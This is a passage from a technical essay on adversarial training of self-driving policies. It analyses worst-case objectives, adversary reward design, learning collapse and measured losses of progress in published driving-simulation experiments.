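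Now suppose that 80% of drivers always yield, 20% always close the gap, and a driver's first reaction shows which kind they are. The car edges forward, then enters if the driver drops back and waits if not. It scores 9 with a driver who yields and 1 with a driver who doesn't, for an average of 7.4. If only 1% of drivers close gaps, the average is 8.92, slightly more than the 8.9 for going straight in, and the car never crashes.

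Edging forward can still help when reactions are ambiguous. Suppose drivers who yield drop back 90% of the time, and drivers who close gaps drop back 10% of the time as a bluff. A driver who drops back then has a 2.7% chance of closing the gap, which is below the 7.3% threshold, so the car enters. If the driver doesn't drop back, the chance is 69% and the car waits. This policy averages 4.7 points, more than twice the score for waiting, but crashes in 2% of merges.

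A fixed character isn't enough, though. If the adversary can make every driver a closer, edging forward scores 1 and waiting scores 2. The car gains from finding out what a driver is like only if it is likely enough to meet one who will let it in.

The driving policy also needs a memory, or an estimate of the other driver's character based on earlier behavior. Iyengar proved that if a policy responds only to the present state, a fixed adversary can hurt it exactly as much as one that keeps changing. But the best policy against a fixed adversary learns from its history. A driving network that sees only current positions and speeds can't fully benefit from drivers' lasting habits. Nilim and El Ghaoui found that the difference between fixed and changing probabilities disappears over a long enough horizon, but their controller used only the current state and the time, so it couldn't learn about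 its opponent in either case.

Which assumption is right depends on what is uncertain. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a delivery drone. A dented blade makes it drift with an unknown but constant probability, whereas wind keeps changing. The paper proves that when the decision-maker can't observe the full state, these two assumptions can lead to different best achievable scores. A driver's character is also hidden, and it is likely to stay much the same during a merge of a few seconds, so it seems closer to the dented blade than to the wind.

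Researchers use rectangular uncertainty anyway because it makes the problem solvable. Finding the best policy against a fixed adversary is NP-hard, according to the published version of Iyengar's paper, as quoted in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024). This means that no fast general method is known. The changeable adversary gives a pessimistic bound that computers can calculate. This is a sensible way to get a guarantee, but the resulting policy gains nothing by testing whether a driver will yield.

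Some methods compromise by limiting the adversary. Goyal and Grand-Clement tie the probabilities in different states to a few shared factors, so the adversary can't choose the worst case for each state separately. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) limits how many states can depart from their expected behaviour. If this limit lets the adversary close only one gap in a batch of separate merges, always entering beats always waiting once there are at least 14 merges, because one in 14 is about 7.1%, just below the threshold in the original example.

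Driving simulations support the idea that knowing other drivers' traits is valuable. Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, compared a planner given every driver's hidden traits with one that treated all drivers as alike. The first performed significantly better in motorway lane changes, and the gap between them is the most a car could gain by inferring the traits itself. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a car that acted to draw out information did better than one that learned only by observation.

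Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026), in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, describe a car that assigns probabilities to the other driver's possible intentions, such as yielding or merging aggressively. The car favours actions that should make it surer of the driver's intention, while keeping the average loss over the worst outcomes below a limit. They report more successful merges and shorter completion times than with existing methods. These systems depend on drivers having habits or intentions that last long enough to be useful. The 2023 paper lists its fixed driver model as an assumption for later work to relax.

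Adversarial driving systems rarely solve a rectangular problem explicitly. Their adversary is usually a neural network whose parameters stay fixed while the policy trains against it, which seems closer to a driver with a consistent character. But if every opponent closes the gap, the policy still learns nothing about its opponent by edging forward. For edging forward to be informative, the policy would need to encounter both helpful and hostile drivers without being told in advance which was which.

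### What should the adversary be paid for?

Some researchers think that rewarding the adversary for lost speed and comfort, as a zero-sum game does, draws its training away from causing crashes. Others think that an adversary rewarded only for crashes misses too many other driving problems.

Suppose the adversary in the merge can close at most 10% of gaps and can also block the road. If it is rewarded only for collisions, it gains nothing by blocking a waiting car. Waiting then scores 2 and entering scores −1, so the car waits. If the adversary is instead rewarded for any reward the car loses, it blocks the waiting car, whose score falls to −20, and entering becomes the better choice. The car's own reward function is the same in both cases.

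Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, make the case for paying only for collisions. They argue that a zero-sum adversary may drift towards reducing efficiency or comfort instead of causing serious failures. Their own reward function illustrates the concern. At each step the policy earns

$$r = \frac{v}{v_{\max}} - c$$

where $v$ is its speed, $v_{\max}$ is the maximum speed, and $c$ is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Reverse the sign, and holding the car at half speed for two steps is worth as much to the adversary as a crash, apart from any progress that the crash prevents later. The researchers instead give the adversary $c$ alone. The game is then general-sum, meaning that one side's gain need not equal the other's loss.

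The adversary in this study slightly alters the car's readings of its own speed and heading, and of the positions and speeds of the six nearest vehicles, but doesn't control any traffic. The task is a left turn across oncoming traffic. With no interference, the trained policy completed every turn at an average of 12.57 metres a second, about 4% slower than the fastest method. Under the strongest interference tested, it succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 68% for the best alternative.

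So rewarding the adversary only for collisions didn't make this car freeze. That isn't strong evidence against the refuge argument, because the car's own reward gave it little reason to stop. A stationary car earns nothing, while a car that drives ten steps at full speed and then crashes earns 9. The researchers discouraged crashes through a separate limit on collision risk and also required the car to act similarly with and without the interference. Their main comparison doesn't include the same system with a zero-sum adversary, so it can't show how much the adversary's reward mattered.

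*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, the ADV-0 paper, takes the opposite view. It argues that an adversary aiming only at collisions can't find other failures, such as leaving the road, and that the policy may then prepare for particular crashes but remain vulnerable to other failures. It also blames the mismatch between the adversary's goal and the policy's for overly aggressive adversaries that overwhelm the policy.

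If the adversary is rewarded for all the reward the car loses, waiting no longer protects the car, but simple obstruction becomes a good attack. The adversary can block a slip road just by staying where it is, which takes less skill than closing a gap at the right moment. If the car has no way round, it can't learn anything useful from the delay. ADV-0 partly guards against this by keeping its adversary close to recorded traffic, so any obstruction has to be reasonably plausible.

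Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, suggest a different payment. They argue that zero-sum training produces over-conservative policies because it encourages scenarios that nobody could solve. Their adversary maximises

$$\alpha\,(-R) + (1-\alpha)\,V^{*}$$

where $R$ is the return of the policy in training and $V^{*}$ is the best return that any policy could get in the same scenario. They estimate $V^{*}$ by training a second policy there. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the usual worst case. At 0.5, the adversary maximises regret, which is the difference between the best possible return and the actual one.

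On the merge, a regret-maximising adversary gains nothing by blocking the road, because no policy could do better there. If the car always waits, the adversary does the most damage by yielding, since the car then misses a chance to gain 8 points. If the car enters too often, closing the gap causes more regret, so the adversary switches to that. The car's best policy is to enter just under 7.3% of the time. It still waits at about 93% of gaps, even though the adversary no longer gains by obstructing it.

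Lowering $\alpha$ makes the car enter more often. It enters about 29% of the time at 0.2 and always enters below about 0.07, because the adversary's objective then ranks a scenario with a high best score above one that ends in a crash. The method can also adjust $\alpha$ automatically during training. Huang and colleagues report more stable training and better performance across different test conditions in simulations of robot control and motorway merging. On this merge, though, no value of $\alpha$ makes the car respond to how often real drivers close gaps, because that rate doesn't appear in the adversary's objective either.

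## What does a policy learn when the adversary leaves it no way out?

The car in the merge example could always wait. A stronger adversary may remove that option, for instance by hitting the car while it waits on the slip road. Every action then ends in a crash, so the policy can't learn from the drive which action to prefer. Worst-case training can also produce a bad driver this way, but one that doesn't look timid.

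### Learning needs a difference between actions

Ma and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both train their policies with policy gradients, which compare the result of an action with the policy's average result. In its simplest form, the update follows the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[(G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the average return, $G$ is the return that followed action $a$ in state $s$, and $b$ is the policy's average return from that state. The last factor is the change to the parameters $\theta$ that makes action $a$ more likely.

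Suppose another car cuts in, and the policy is equally likely to brake, hold its speed or swerve. If braking scores −5 and the other two actions end in a crash at −100, the average is about −68. Braking scores about 63 points above average, so the update makes it more likely. If the other car cuts in so late that braking also ends in a crash, all three actions score −100, the difference from the average, $G - b$, is zero for each, and the policy doesn't change.

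Training can stall this way even without an adversary. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book about training language models, describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. The model failed every attempt at its task, so the algorithm had no successes to reinforce.

A scenario can also be solvable but too hard for the current policy. If a policy survives a scenario 1% of the time and makes eight attempts before each update, all eight fail in 92% of updates. *No Regrets* (2024), a paper on choosing what an agent should train on, measures a task's learnability as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. Learnability is 0.25 at a 50% success rate and about 0.01 at 1%. It is zero if the agent always fails or always succeeds, so by this measure an impossible scenario is as useless for training as one the car always handles.

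According to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), training on both crashes and near misses works better than training on crashes alone. The team measured a 90% improvement in safety performance at its test facility. Project leader Henry Liu points out that in a near miss, the vehicle found a way to avoid the crash. But near misses are also about a thousand times more common than crashes in simulated testing, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

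### Why adversaries make scenarios impossible

A worst-case objective does not require the adversary to leave the policy a way to succeed. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained agents to cross mazes built by an adversary. An adversary rewarded only for the agent's failure had an incentive to make the goal unreachable. On a hand-designed labyrinth, agents trained against this adversary succeeded in 10% of trials, compared with 40% for agents whose adversary had to leave a solution.

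Dennis and colleagues also trained a one-legged hopping robot against an adversary that twisted its joints. Over 300 rounds, they raised the adversary's strength from a tenth of the robot's to equal the robot's. Once the adversary reached full strength, it drove the robot's reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training.

An adversary can also improve too quickly for the policy to keep up, even when the task is solvable. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, note that for systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful attack is easier to learn than a stable controller. The same is probably true of some traffic situations, since blocking a lane takes less skill than getting past someone who is trying to block it.

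### Giving up can look bold or timid

Even when a crash is unavoidable, drives rarely score exactly the same. One car may travel ten metres farther than another before crashing, or steer less sharply, and the algorithm learns from these differences. A policy rewarded for distance may learn to drive as fast as possible before the crash, while one whose penalty grows with impact speed may learn to brake.

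Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, give two small examples with opposite results:

- **The bowl.** An adversary hides a bowl in one of three cabinets, one of which is locked. A robot that can't see the bowl decides whether to look for it, and loses points if it tries and fails. Because the adversary can use the locked cabinet, the robot never tries at the game's equilibrium.
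- **Lava World.** A robot searches for a hidden goal on a small platform surrounded by lava. It loses 1 point for every step without reaching the goal, up to 20 steps, and 15 points for stepping into the lava, which ends the attempt. The adversary learns to put the goal in the lava. Searching the platform to the end would score −20, so the robot learns to jump in immediately.

The robots behave differently because doing nothing carries no penalty in the first example and a 20-point penalty in the second. The same distinction applies to a car. If the road ahead is blocked but the car can stop safely, it has no way through, and learning to stop is the timid answer from the merge example. If the car will crash even when it stops, it has no way out, so stopping is no better than any other action.

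Mei and colleagues blur this distinction. They argue that unavoidable collisions remove the learning signal and so make the policy drive too conservatively. They are right that the signal disappears, but an update without a signal doesn't push the policy towards caution or anything else. Their test of whether a scenario is solvable also requires a scripted expert both to avoid a collision and to cover enough of the route, so scenarios where the only safe option is to stop fail the test, as do those where a crash is certain.

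Their results don't show the conservative effect either. In normal traffic, policies trained against an unrestricted adversary covered 75.7% of the route and crashed in 16.0% of scenarios. Policies trained only on log replay covered 73.7% and crashed in 18.7%. Both differences are modest, about one standard deviation across training runs, but timid policies would be expected to cover less of the route. Steering the adversary towards solvable scenarios improved both figures slightly more, which suggests that the unsolvable ones had mostly wasted training time.

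### An adversary on an empty road

Lanier and colleagues cite Ma and colleagues for the claim that an adversary makes a policy overly cautious by posing impossible problems. But Ma and colleagues' experiment had no other vehicles on the road, and the problem was solvable.

The car started in the middle of three lanes at 10 metres a second and had ten seconds to reach and hold a randomly chosen lane. The adversary could change its steering by up to 4 degrees and its acceleration by up to 0.6 metres per second squared. A "collision" meant leaving the road. Ma and colleagues report a third failure of zero-sum training, besides the excessive caution and early failures mentioned in the first section. The adversary always applied the largest disturbance it could, and the policy overfitted to that. If the adversary always turns the wheel 4 degrees to the left, for example, the policy can learn to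 always steer 4 degrees to the right, and the car then veers off its line as soon as the adversary is gone.

The reward function could explain why the car was cautious even on an empty road. At each step, the car earned 3 points for being within 5 centimetres of the target line and at most 1 point if it was further away. Its speed added or subtracted at most half a point. The same steering error moves a slow car sideways less than a fast one, so the car could earn more by slowing down to stay on the line. The published efficiency score combines speed with lane position, so it can't confirm this explanation.

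### Paying the adversary to hold back

Ma and colleagues' remedy was to add a cooperative term $r_c$ to the adversary's reward:

$$r_{\text{adversary}} = -\,r_{\text{policy}} + r_c$$

At each step, the adversary earns 3 points for keeping its steering disturbance below the maximum and another 3 for doing the same with acceleration. Early in training, the policy does badly under any disturbance, weak or strong, so the bonus favours weak ones. As the policy improves, weak disturbances do less damage, and the adversary has to give up some of the bonus to attack more strongly.

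The bonus may have changed the adversary's incentives more than this explanation suggests. The car could earn at most 3.5 points per step, so an adversary that stayed below both limits gained at least 2.5 per step. If the car left the road, the adversary received at most 11 points and the drive ended. It could earn that much in five more steps, or a quarter of a second. By these numbers, the adversary did better by keeping the car on the road and pushing it off its line than by causing a crash.

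The researchers compared a conventionally trained baseline with four adversarially trained policies. They used two adversarial methods, each with and without the cooperative term. In Pinto and colleagues' method, each player trains against the other's latest version, while in neural fictitious self-play, each player trains against an average of the other's past behaviour.

Only fictitious self-play with the cooperative term improved safety, and it lost a little efficiency. Most of the others became both less safe and less efficient. The successful policy never left the road, even when the researchers stopped training it and trained a new adversary against it. The baseline did well at first in the same test, but its performance fell quickly as the new adversary improved.

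Small training batches may partly explain the poor performance. To keep training times similar, Ma and colleagues gave the adversarially trained policies batches of experience a tenth the size of the baseline's. But the successful policy's batches were just as small, so batch size can't be the whole explanation.

That policy's record also shows that the others had a way out and failed to find it. Ma and colleagues think the adversary had become too strong for the policies to recover at that stage of training. When they used Pinto and colleagues' method, they started from a partly trained driver, but that wasn't enough to prevent the failure.

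### A blocked merge

In Huang and colleagues' task, the ego vehicle had to merge from a ramp without hitting another car or the end of the ramp. The adversary controlled how aggressively the other car accelerated, but that car had to stay in the middle lane. In the zero-sum version, the adversary was updated three times for each update to the policy.

The adversary learned to block the lane before the ego vehicle could enter it. After about 20 rounds of training, the policy's score had fallen to the lowest possible level even when tested with the adversary switched off, and it never recovered.

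The car drove into the end of the ramp, whereas a timid one would have held back. Huang and colleagues describe the blocked scenario as completely unsolvable, so stopping safely was apparently not an option during training. The result is a collapse in learning rather than evidence that worst-case training makes cars over-cautious.

To keep scenarios solvable, they gave the adversary the mixed objective from the last section, $\alpha\,(-R) + (1-\alpha)\,V^{*}$, which weighs the policy's own return $R$ against the best possible return $V^{*}$. Suppose a successful merge scores 10, a crash scores −100, and the current policy can merge only on a clear road. The adversary's score for each scenario is then:

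| Scenario | $R$ | $V^{*}$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 10 | 10 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Aggressive driver, but a way past | −100 | 10 | 100 | 55 | 10 |
| Lane completely blocked | −100 | −100 | 100 | 0 | −100 |

With $\alpha$ at 1, the adversary scores as much for blocking the lane as for a difficult but passable attack, and blocking is probably easier to learn. At 0.5, it scores highest when it leaves a way through that the policy hasn't found yet. At 0, it avoids impossible scenarios, but the policy's failures no longer add to the adversary's score, so it is not rewarded for making the merge difficult.

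With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the ego vehicle learned to enter the middle lane and continue straight to the leftmost lane, out of the aggressive car's reach. This policy also scored better than the others when the researchers varied the other car's aggressiveness. But its training used a different learning algorithm as well as a different objective, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from $\alpha$.

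Dennis and colleagues, who used the same idea of regret in their mazes, prove that if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimising the largest regret also produces a policy that does so. The proof requires the gap in score between success and failure to be larger than the differences among successes or among failures. The last section's merge doesn't meet this condition if success means getting onto the road without delay, because the two ways of failing score 2 and −100. This helps explain why minimising regret left that car waiting at most gaps.

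Learning can also stall when the adversary maximizes regret. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that once the agent has reduced its largest regret as far as possible, the adversary keeps choosing scenarios where the agent can't improve further. For example, a junction in thick fog may leave some regret whatever the car does. If the adversary keeps sending the car there, the car never practises the roundabout, where it could still improve.

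Huang and colleagues' evidence for over-conservatism comes from a different task, in which a policy lands a simulated spacecraft while an adversary delays its commands by up to ten steps. Policies trained with $\alpha$ at 0.4 or 0.5 handled delays well, while those trained at 0 did not. The researchers describe the policies trained at 0.6 and 1 as overly conservative, but they compared policies by total reward, which would be low whether the lander hovered too long or crashed. Even if these policies were too cautious, results from a lunar lander are weak evidence about cars in traffic.

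### Telling timidity, collapse and overfitting apart

Because all three can lower a policy's average score, researchers need to test the finished policy in several settings. In clear cases, the results should look roughly like this:

| Policy | Empty road | Ordinary traffic | Adversary from training | New adversary of similar strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | Arrives | Few crashes, little progress | Few crashes, little progress | Few crashes, little progress |
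| Collapsed | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Overfitted to one opponent | May fail | Unpredictable | Does well | Does much worse |

For the last column, researchers can freeze the policy and train a new adversary against it, as Ma and colleagues did. Testing the policy against weaker opponents is also worthwhile. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary* (2022) warns that an agent trained for long enough against the strongest adversary may do poorly against others.

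A new adversary may also find attacks that the first one missed. *Variational Adversarial Training Towards Policies with Improved Robustness* points out that worst-case training can be too optimistic, because the true worst case is hard to find, and too pessimistic, because the permitted adversaries include implausible ones. The paper finds that these two errors don't cancel out. A policy could therefore wait needlessly at a merge and still be vulnerable to a simple attack elsewhere.

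Training records also help. If nearly every attempt at a scenario ends in a crash with about the same score, the policy has little to learn from. A timid policy that waits every time can also produce nearly identical scores, so researchers need to check how the drives end. For example, a car that stops safely on the ramp and one that hits the end of it may both get zero for merging.

Researchers can test whether a scenario has a solution by training a second policy on that scenario alone. If the second policy succeeds, the first had something to learn, but a failure doesn't prove the scenario unsolvable, because a better driver may still solve it. Failures by Mei and colleagues' scripted expert are also inconclusive, even though the expert can see where every other vehicle will go. It brakes for threats from the front or side and accelerates away from threats behind, but it has no rule for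 swerving, so some of the scenarios it fails could have a solution that requires steering.

To check whether the objective itself favours waiting, researchers can restart worst-case training from a policy that already drives competently. They can then see whether the new policy keeps driving and scores higher than the one that waits.

Some policies belong in more than one row of the table. The car in the merge example waits because every opponent it met in training closed the gap, so its caution is in a sense overfitted to them. Testing it against another hostile driver wouldn't reveal this, because waiting also protects it from that driver. The problem appears only when the car waits for drivers who would have let it in.

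## How much progress do adversarially trained policies lose in experiments?

The clearest measured loss comes from a policy that only had to follow another car along a motorway. In *ARC*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden started with a policy that imitated a simulator's built-in driver, which aims to stay two seconds behind the vehicle in front. In ordinary simulated traffic, this policy kept an average headway of 1.99 seconds, or about 57 metres. After further training against an adversary driving the lead car, its average headway in ordinary traffic rose to 21.08 seconds, with a gap of about 585 metres. Neither version had a collision in ordinary traffic, so the extra distance brought no measured safety gain there.

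### Why the car fell so far behind

The policy controlled only the following car's accelerator and brake. The adversary could drive the lead car at 12 to 30 metres per second and brake at up to 6 metres per second squared. The researchers chose these limits so that the following car could always avoid a collision.

At each step, the adversary earned

$$r = \min\left(\frac{1}{t_h},\ 100\right)$$

where $t_h$ is the following car's headway in seconds. It earned 0.5 at a headway of two seconds and about 0.05 at 21 seconds. The following car had no reward of its own, and training simply pushed it towards whatever made the adversary do worse. Falling back always did that and carried no penalty. In terms of the earlier merge example, waiting was free.

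The experiment therefore shows what happens when the objective has no term for progress. It is weaker evidence about systems such as ADV-0, which reward the car for making progress.

The car also lost less progress than the gap suggests. On average, the lead car pulled away at 2.1 metres a second. If the test drives lasted five minutes, as the training drives did, the following car covered about 640 metres, or roughly 7%, less than the lead car. Its passengers would have arrived a little over 20 seconds late. The effect on other traffic would be much worse, because a lane of cars 21 seconds apart carries about 170 vehicles an hour, compared with about 1,800 at two seconds.

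The extra distance did help against hostile drivers. The researchers trained five new adversaries against each finished policy, for 2,500 drives each. The original policy crashed in an average of 800 of those drives, while the policy with the 21-second headway never crashed.

### Tying the policy to its old habits

To prevent this timidity, *ARC* adds a distillation loss, which penalises the policy for departing from what the original policy would have done in the same situation. The full loss, which training tries to reduce, is

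$$L = -L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda\,\lvert a - a_{\text{orig}}\rvert$$

Here $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's training loss, which the car is trained to increase. The car's pedal command is $a$, the original policy's command is $a_{\text{orig}}$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the original policy. This penalty adds up for a car that drifts back in ordinary traffic, because it keeps departing from the original policy. A car that brakes harder than the original policy in an emergency incurs the penalty only briefly.

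With this tie and the same kind of fixed adversary, the average headway fell to 3.3 seconds. But the car now had 55 collisions in ordinary traffic, and it crashed in 2,490 of 2,500 drives against new adversaries. It had overfitted to the one adversary it trained against. The untied policy may have overfitted too, with its very large headway hiding the problem.

Letting the adversary learn alongside the car brought the headway down to 2.02 seconds and eliminated the collisions in ordinary traffic. New adversaries still caused 1,150 crashes, compared with 800 for the original policy. Training against several adversaries at once worked better. Crashes fell to 456 with five adversaries, 224 with ten, and 78 with 25, the last about 90% fewer than with the original policy. The headway in ordinary traffic was back to 1.99 seconds in all three cases. With 50 adversaries, crashes rose again to 320,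 possibly because the researchers kept the total number of training drives fixed, which left too few for each adversary.

A policy can become much more robust without losing any measurable progress, at least when it responds to one other vehicle and controls only acceleration and braking.

The researchers tested a fixed adversary with and without the tie, but they tested adversaries that kept learning only with it. An adversary that keeps learning without the tie would be the closest to worst-case training as the first section defined it. The timid car had trained against a fixed adversary. A car facing one that kept learning would probably have fallen back too without the tie, since falling back would still have carried no penalty, but the experiment can't confirm that. It also can't show how much of the normal progress was due to the tie.

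### Slower driving in recorded city traffic

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, measured speed directly in a more realistic setting. Their simulator rebuilds nine-second traffic scenes recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo. They trained policies on 300 scenes and tested them on 70 others, using the same learning algorithm but four kinds of training traffic:

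- **Replay only.** This is log replay with no adversary.
- **CAT.** This 2023 system, by Zhang and colleagues, takes 32 plausible paths for a nearby vehicle from a traffic-prediction model and picks the one most likely to hit the ego vehicle.
- **A rule-based adversary.** It bends another vehicle's path through points on the ego vehicle's expected route, so that the vehicle cuts in or blocks the way.
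- **SAGE.** This is the researchers' own system. It blends an aggressive traffic generator with a more realistic one, and its attacks become more frequent and more aggressive as training continues.

In ordinary log replay, the policy trained against CAT drove 20% slower than the one trained on replay alone, and the policy trained against the rule-based adversary drove 34% slower. Both also covered less of their routes. The policy trained against SAGE drove 3% faster and covered more of its route.

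The policy trained against the rule-based adversary had an average speed of 6.00 in ordinary scenes and 5.99 when SAGE attacked it. The published tables give no unit, though metres per second would make sense. An average over a whole scene could hide a brief reaction to an attack, but the car was clearly slow even in ordinary scenes.

Whether these policies were timid depends on whether their lower speed made them safer. Collisions fell from 23% of drives with the replay-trained policy to 18% with CAT and 13% with the rule-based adversary. The larger drop is about seven fewer collisions in 70 scenes. But Nie and colleagues also report a combined safety cost, which adds one point for each collision or departure from the road. It was 0.50 per drive for the replay-trained policy, 0.50 for CAT and 0.52 for the rule-based adversary. The slower cars hit other vehicles less often but apparently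 left the road more often, so they were no safer overall by this measure.

The SAGE policy collided in 16% of drives, slightly less often than the CAT policy, while driving nearly 30% faster. The policy trained against the rule-based adversary had the lowest collision rate but covered the smallest share of the route. Dividing the collision rate by the share of the route covered gives about 0.21 for both this policy and the SAGE policy. It is hard to see any benefit from the lower speeds of the CAT and rule-based policies.

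This is the best evidence of timidity among the experiments with recorded traffic, but its cause is unclear. Stronger attacks may make cars slower. The rule-based adversary hit an ordinarily trained policy in 66% of scenes, compared with about 30% for CAT and 28% for SAGE. But attack strength doesn't explain why CAT's policy slowed down and SAGE's didn't, since the two were about equally strong. Implausible behaviour may also play a part. CAT's vehicles sometimes spin in place, and the paper warns that extremely unlikely behaviour could make a policy overly conservative. Yet the rule-based adversary scored better than CAT on behavioural realism and slowed its policy more. SAGE also introduced its attacks gradually, which may have mattered as much as their realism.

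### More progress after adversarial training

In a later experiment, by contrast, adversarially trained policies made more progress. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* tested ADV-0 with six learning algorithms, repeating each training run from five random starts. In ordinary replayed traffic, policies trained against ADV-0 completed 74.2% of their routes on average, compared with 69.2% for those trained on replay alone. They crashed in 15.9% of drives, compared with 20.9%. Mei and colleagues' policies, described in the last section, also covered slightly more of their routes after adversarial training.

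The table shows the main results in ordinary traffic. The 2025 rows come from Nie and colleagues' experiment, and the 2026 rows come from the ADV-0 experiment. A safety failure means that the car collided or left the road.

| Test and training traffic | Route completion | Drives with a collision | Safety failures per drive | Average speed or headway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following, original policy | – | None | – | 1.99 s headway |
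| Car following, fixed adversary, no tie | – | None | – | 21.08 s headway |
| Car following, 25 learning adversaries, with tie | – | None | – | 1.99 s headway |
| City scenes 2025, replay only | 72% | 23% | 0.50 | Speed 9.03 |
| City scenes 2025, CAT | 67% | 18% | 0.50 | Speed 7.21 |
| City scenes 2025, rule-based adversary | 63% | 13% | 0.52 | Speed 6.00 |
| City scenes 2025, SAGE | 77% | 16% | 0.48 | Speed 9.27 |
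| City scenes 2026, replay only | 69% | 21% | 0.59 | – |
| City scenes 2026, CAT | 72% | 18% | 0.53 | – |
| City scenes 2026, heuristic adversary | 68% | 20% | 0.59 | – |
| City scenes 2026, ADV-0 | 74% | 16% | 0.48 | – |

In the two city experiments, CAT reduced route completion by five points in 2025 and raised it by about three in 2026. The 2026 figure is an average over six algorithms, but that doesn't explain the reversal. With TD3, the algorithm that Nie and colleagues used, route completion in 2026 was still higher for CAT (75.5%) than for replay alone (72.7%). Both experiments used the same simulator and Waymo's recordings, and the two papers share their corresponding authors. Since the effect changed sign between such similar experiments, a difference of a few points in either one is weak evidence. ADV-0's comparison doesn't include average speed, so the CAT policies may have been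 slower in 2026 as well.

The learning algorithm can matter more than the adversary. In ADV-0, average route completion across six algorithms was one point lower with the heuristic adversary than with replay alone, entirely because of PPO. PPO's completion fell from 69.7% to 60.8%, while the average for the other five rose slightly. Caution alone doesn't explain PPO's drop, since its collision rate stayed about the same and its total safety failures rose from 0.60 to 0.66 per drive.

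ADV-0's reward function may help explain why its policies kept moving. The car earns a point for each metre of progress, a small bonus for speed and 10 points for arriving. It loses 10 points for a collision or for leaving the road. A car that drives more than 10 metres and then crashes therefore scores better than one that never moves. This reward function would count as reckless under Knox and colleagues' parking comparison, but it discourages the policy from standing still in response to an adversary.

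### Route completion also measures crashes

In these simulations a crash ends the drive, so a policy that crashes less will complete more of its route even if it is no more willing to move. A simple model separates the two effects:

$$C = (1-f)\,c + f\,k$$

- $C$ is the average route completion.
- $f$ is the share of drives that end in a safety failure.
- $c$ is the average completion in drives without a failure.
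- $k$ is the average completion in drives with one.

The papers report average route completion, $C$, and their safety cost can stand in for the failure rate, $f$, if each failure ends a drive. Suppose failed drives end halfway along the route on average, so $k$ is 0.5. For ADV-0's replay-trained policies, $C$ is 0.692 and $f$ is 0.588, which makes $c$, the completion on drives without a failure, about 97%. For the policies trained against ADV-0, $C$ is 0.742 and $f$ is 0.480, which also makes $c$ about 97%. Fewer failures could therefore account for the whole five-point gain in route completion.

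The result still counts against the idea that adversarial training always makes cars timid, because a large loss of progress would have shown up. But it isn't evidence that the cars became more confident. A policy could also lose five points of route completion through hesitation, gain five by crashing less, and end up with the same score.

The same correction doesn't remove the losses in Nie and colleagues' experiment. It gives 94% for the replay-trained policy, 84% for CAT and 77% for the rule-based adversary, so the slower policies seem to have covered less ground even when nothing went wrong. (It also gives 102% for SAGE, which is impossible, so failed drives must sometimes get a little further than halfway.)

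The failure rates are also a reason not to extend these results to real cars. Policies trained against ADV-0 still had a collision or left the road in about 48% of ordinary nine-second scenes on average, and in about 40% with the best of the six learning algorithms. Adversarial training can easily increase the route completion of a policy this poor because it has so many failures to eliminate. A competent driver almost never crashes, so extra caution would prevent far fewer failures and could reduce progress just as much.

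Log replay can also distort the collision rate. If the ego vehicle slows down, the recorded car behind may run into it where a real driver would brake, so some collisions counted against a slow policy might not happen in real traffic.

### Nine seconds is too short

At 9 metres a second, a car covers about 80 metres in a nine-second scene. The car on the slip road in the first section refused ten-second gaps, so a scene could end before one of those gaps closed. If the car doesn't move, we can't tell from the test whether it would have pulled out at the tenth second or never.

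Short scenes can also exaggerate minor hesitation. A three-second pause before pulling out takes up a third of a nine-second scene but would hardly matter on a ten-minute journey. The test might record a car that pauses this way and a car that never joins the motorway alike, as having covered less of a short route than expected.

Averaging across scenes makes permanent waiting even harder to detect. Suppose one scene in 20 requires the car to pull out into traffic, and a policy never does so but drives normally in the other 19. Its average route completion falls by at most five points, which is about the size of the differences in the table and not much more than the typical spread of 3.5 points between ADV-0's replay-trained runs. A policy that never pulls out could therefore be mistaken for a normal one whose training went slightly worse.

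The drives in *ARC*'s training lasted up to five minutes, long enough for a large gap to develop. *ARC* also gave no reward for progress and measured headway directly. These three factors may help explain why its result is so much clearer.

### Stalling, speed and smoothness in ADV-0

The cars in the ADV-0 experiment that stalled were under attack at the time. In one published example, an adversary cuts across a car driving straight ahead, and the car leaves the centre of its lane and stops making progress. Such examples don't show that the car would stall once the adversary had gone.

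ADV-0's method of choosing attacks makes such obstruction more likely. When the researchers chose attacks by how much reward the car would lose, 21% of drives ended in a failure other than a collision, compared with 8% when they chose attacks only by their chance of causing a collision. This gap reflects the difference in incentives described earlier, and both figures were measured with the adversary present.

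The researchers also varied how strictly the system picked the worst available attack. It chooses attack $k$ with probability

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-J_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-J_j/\tau}}$$

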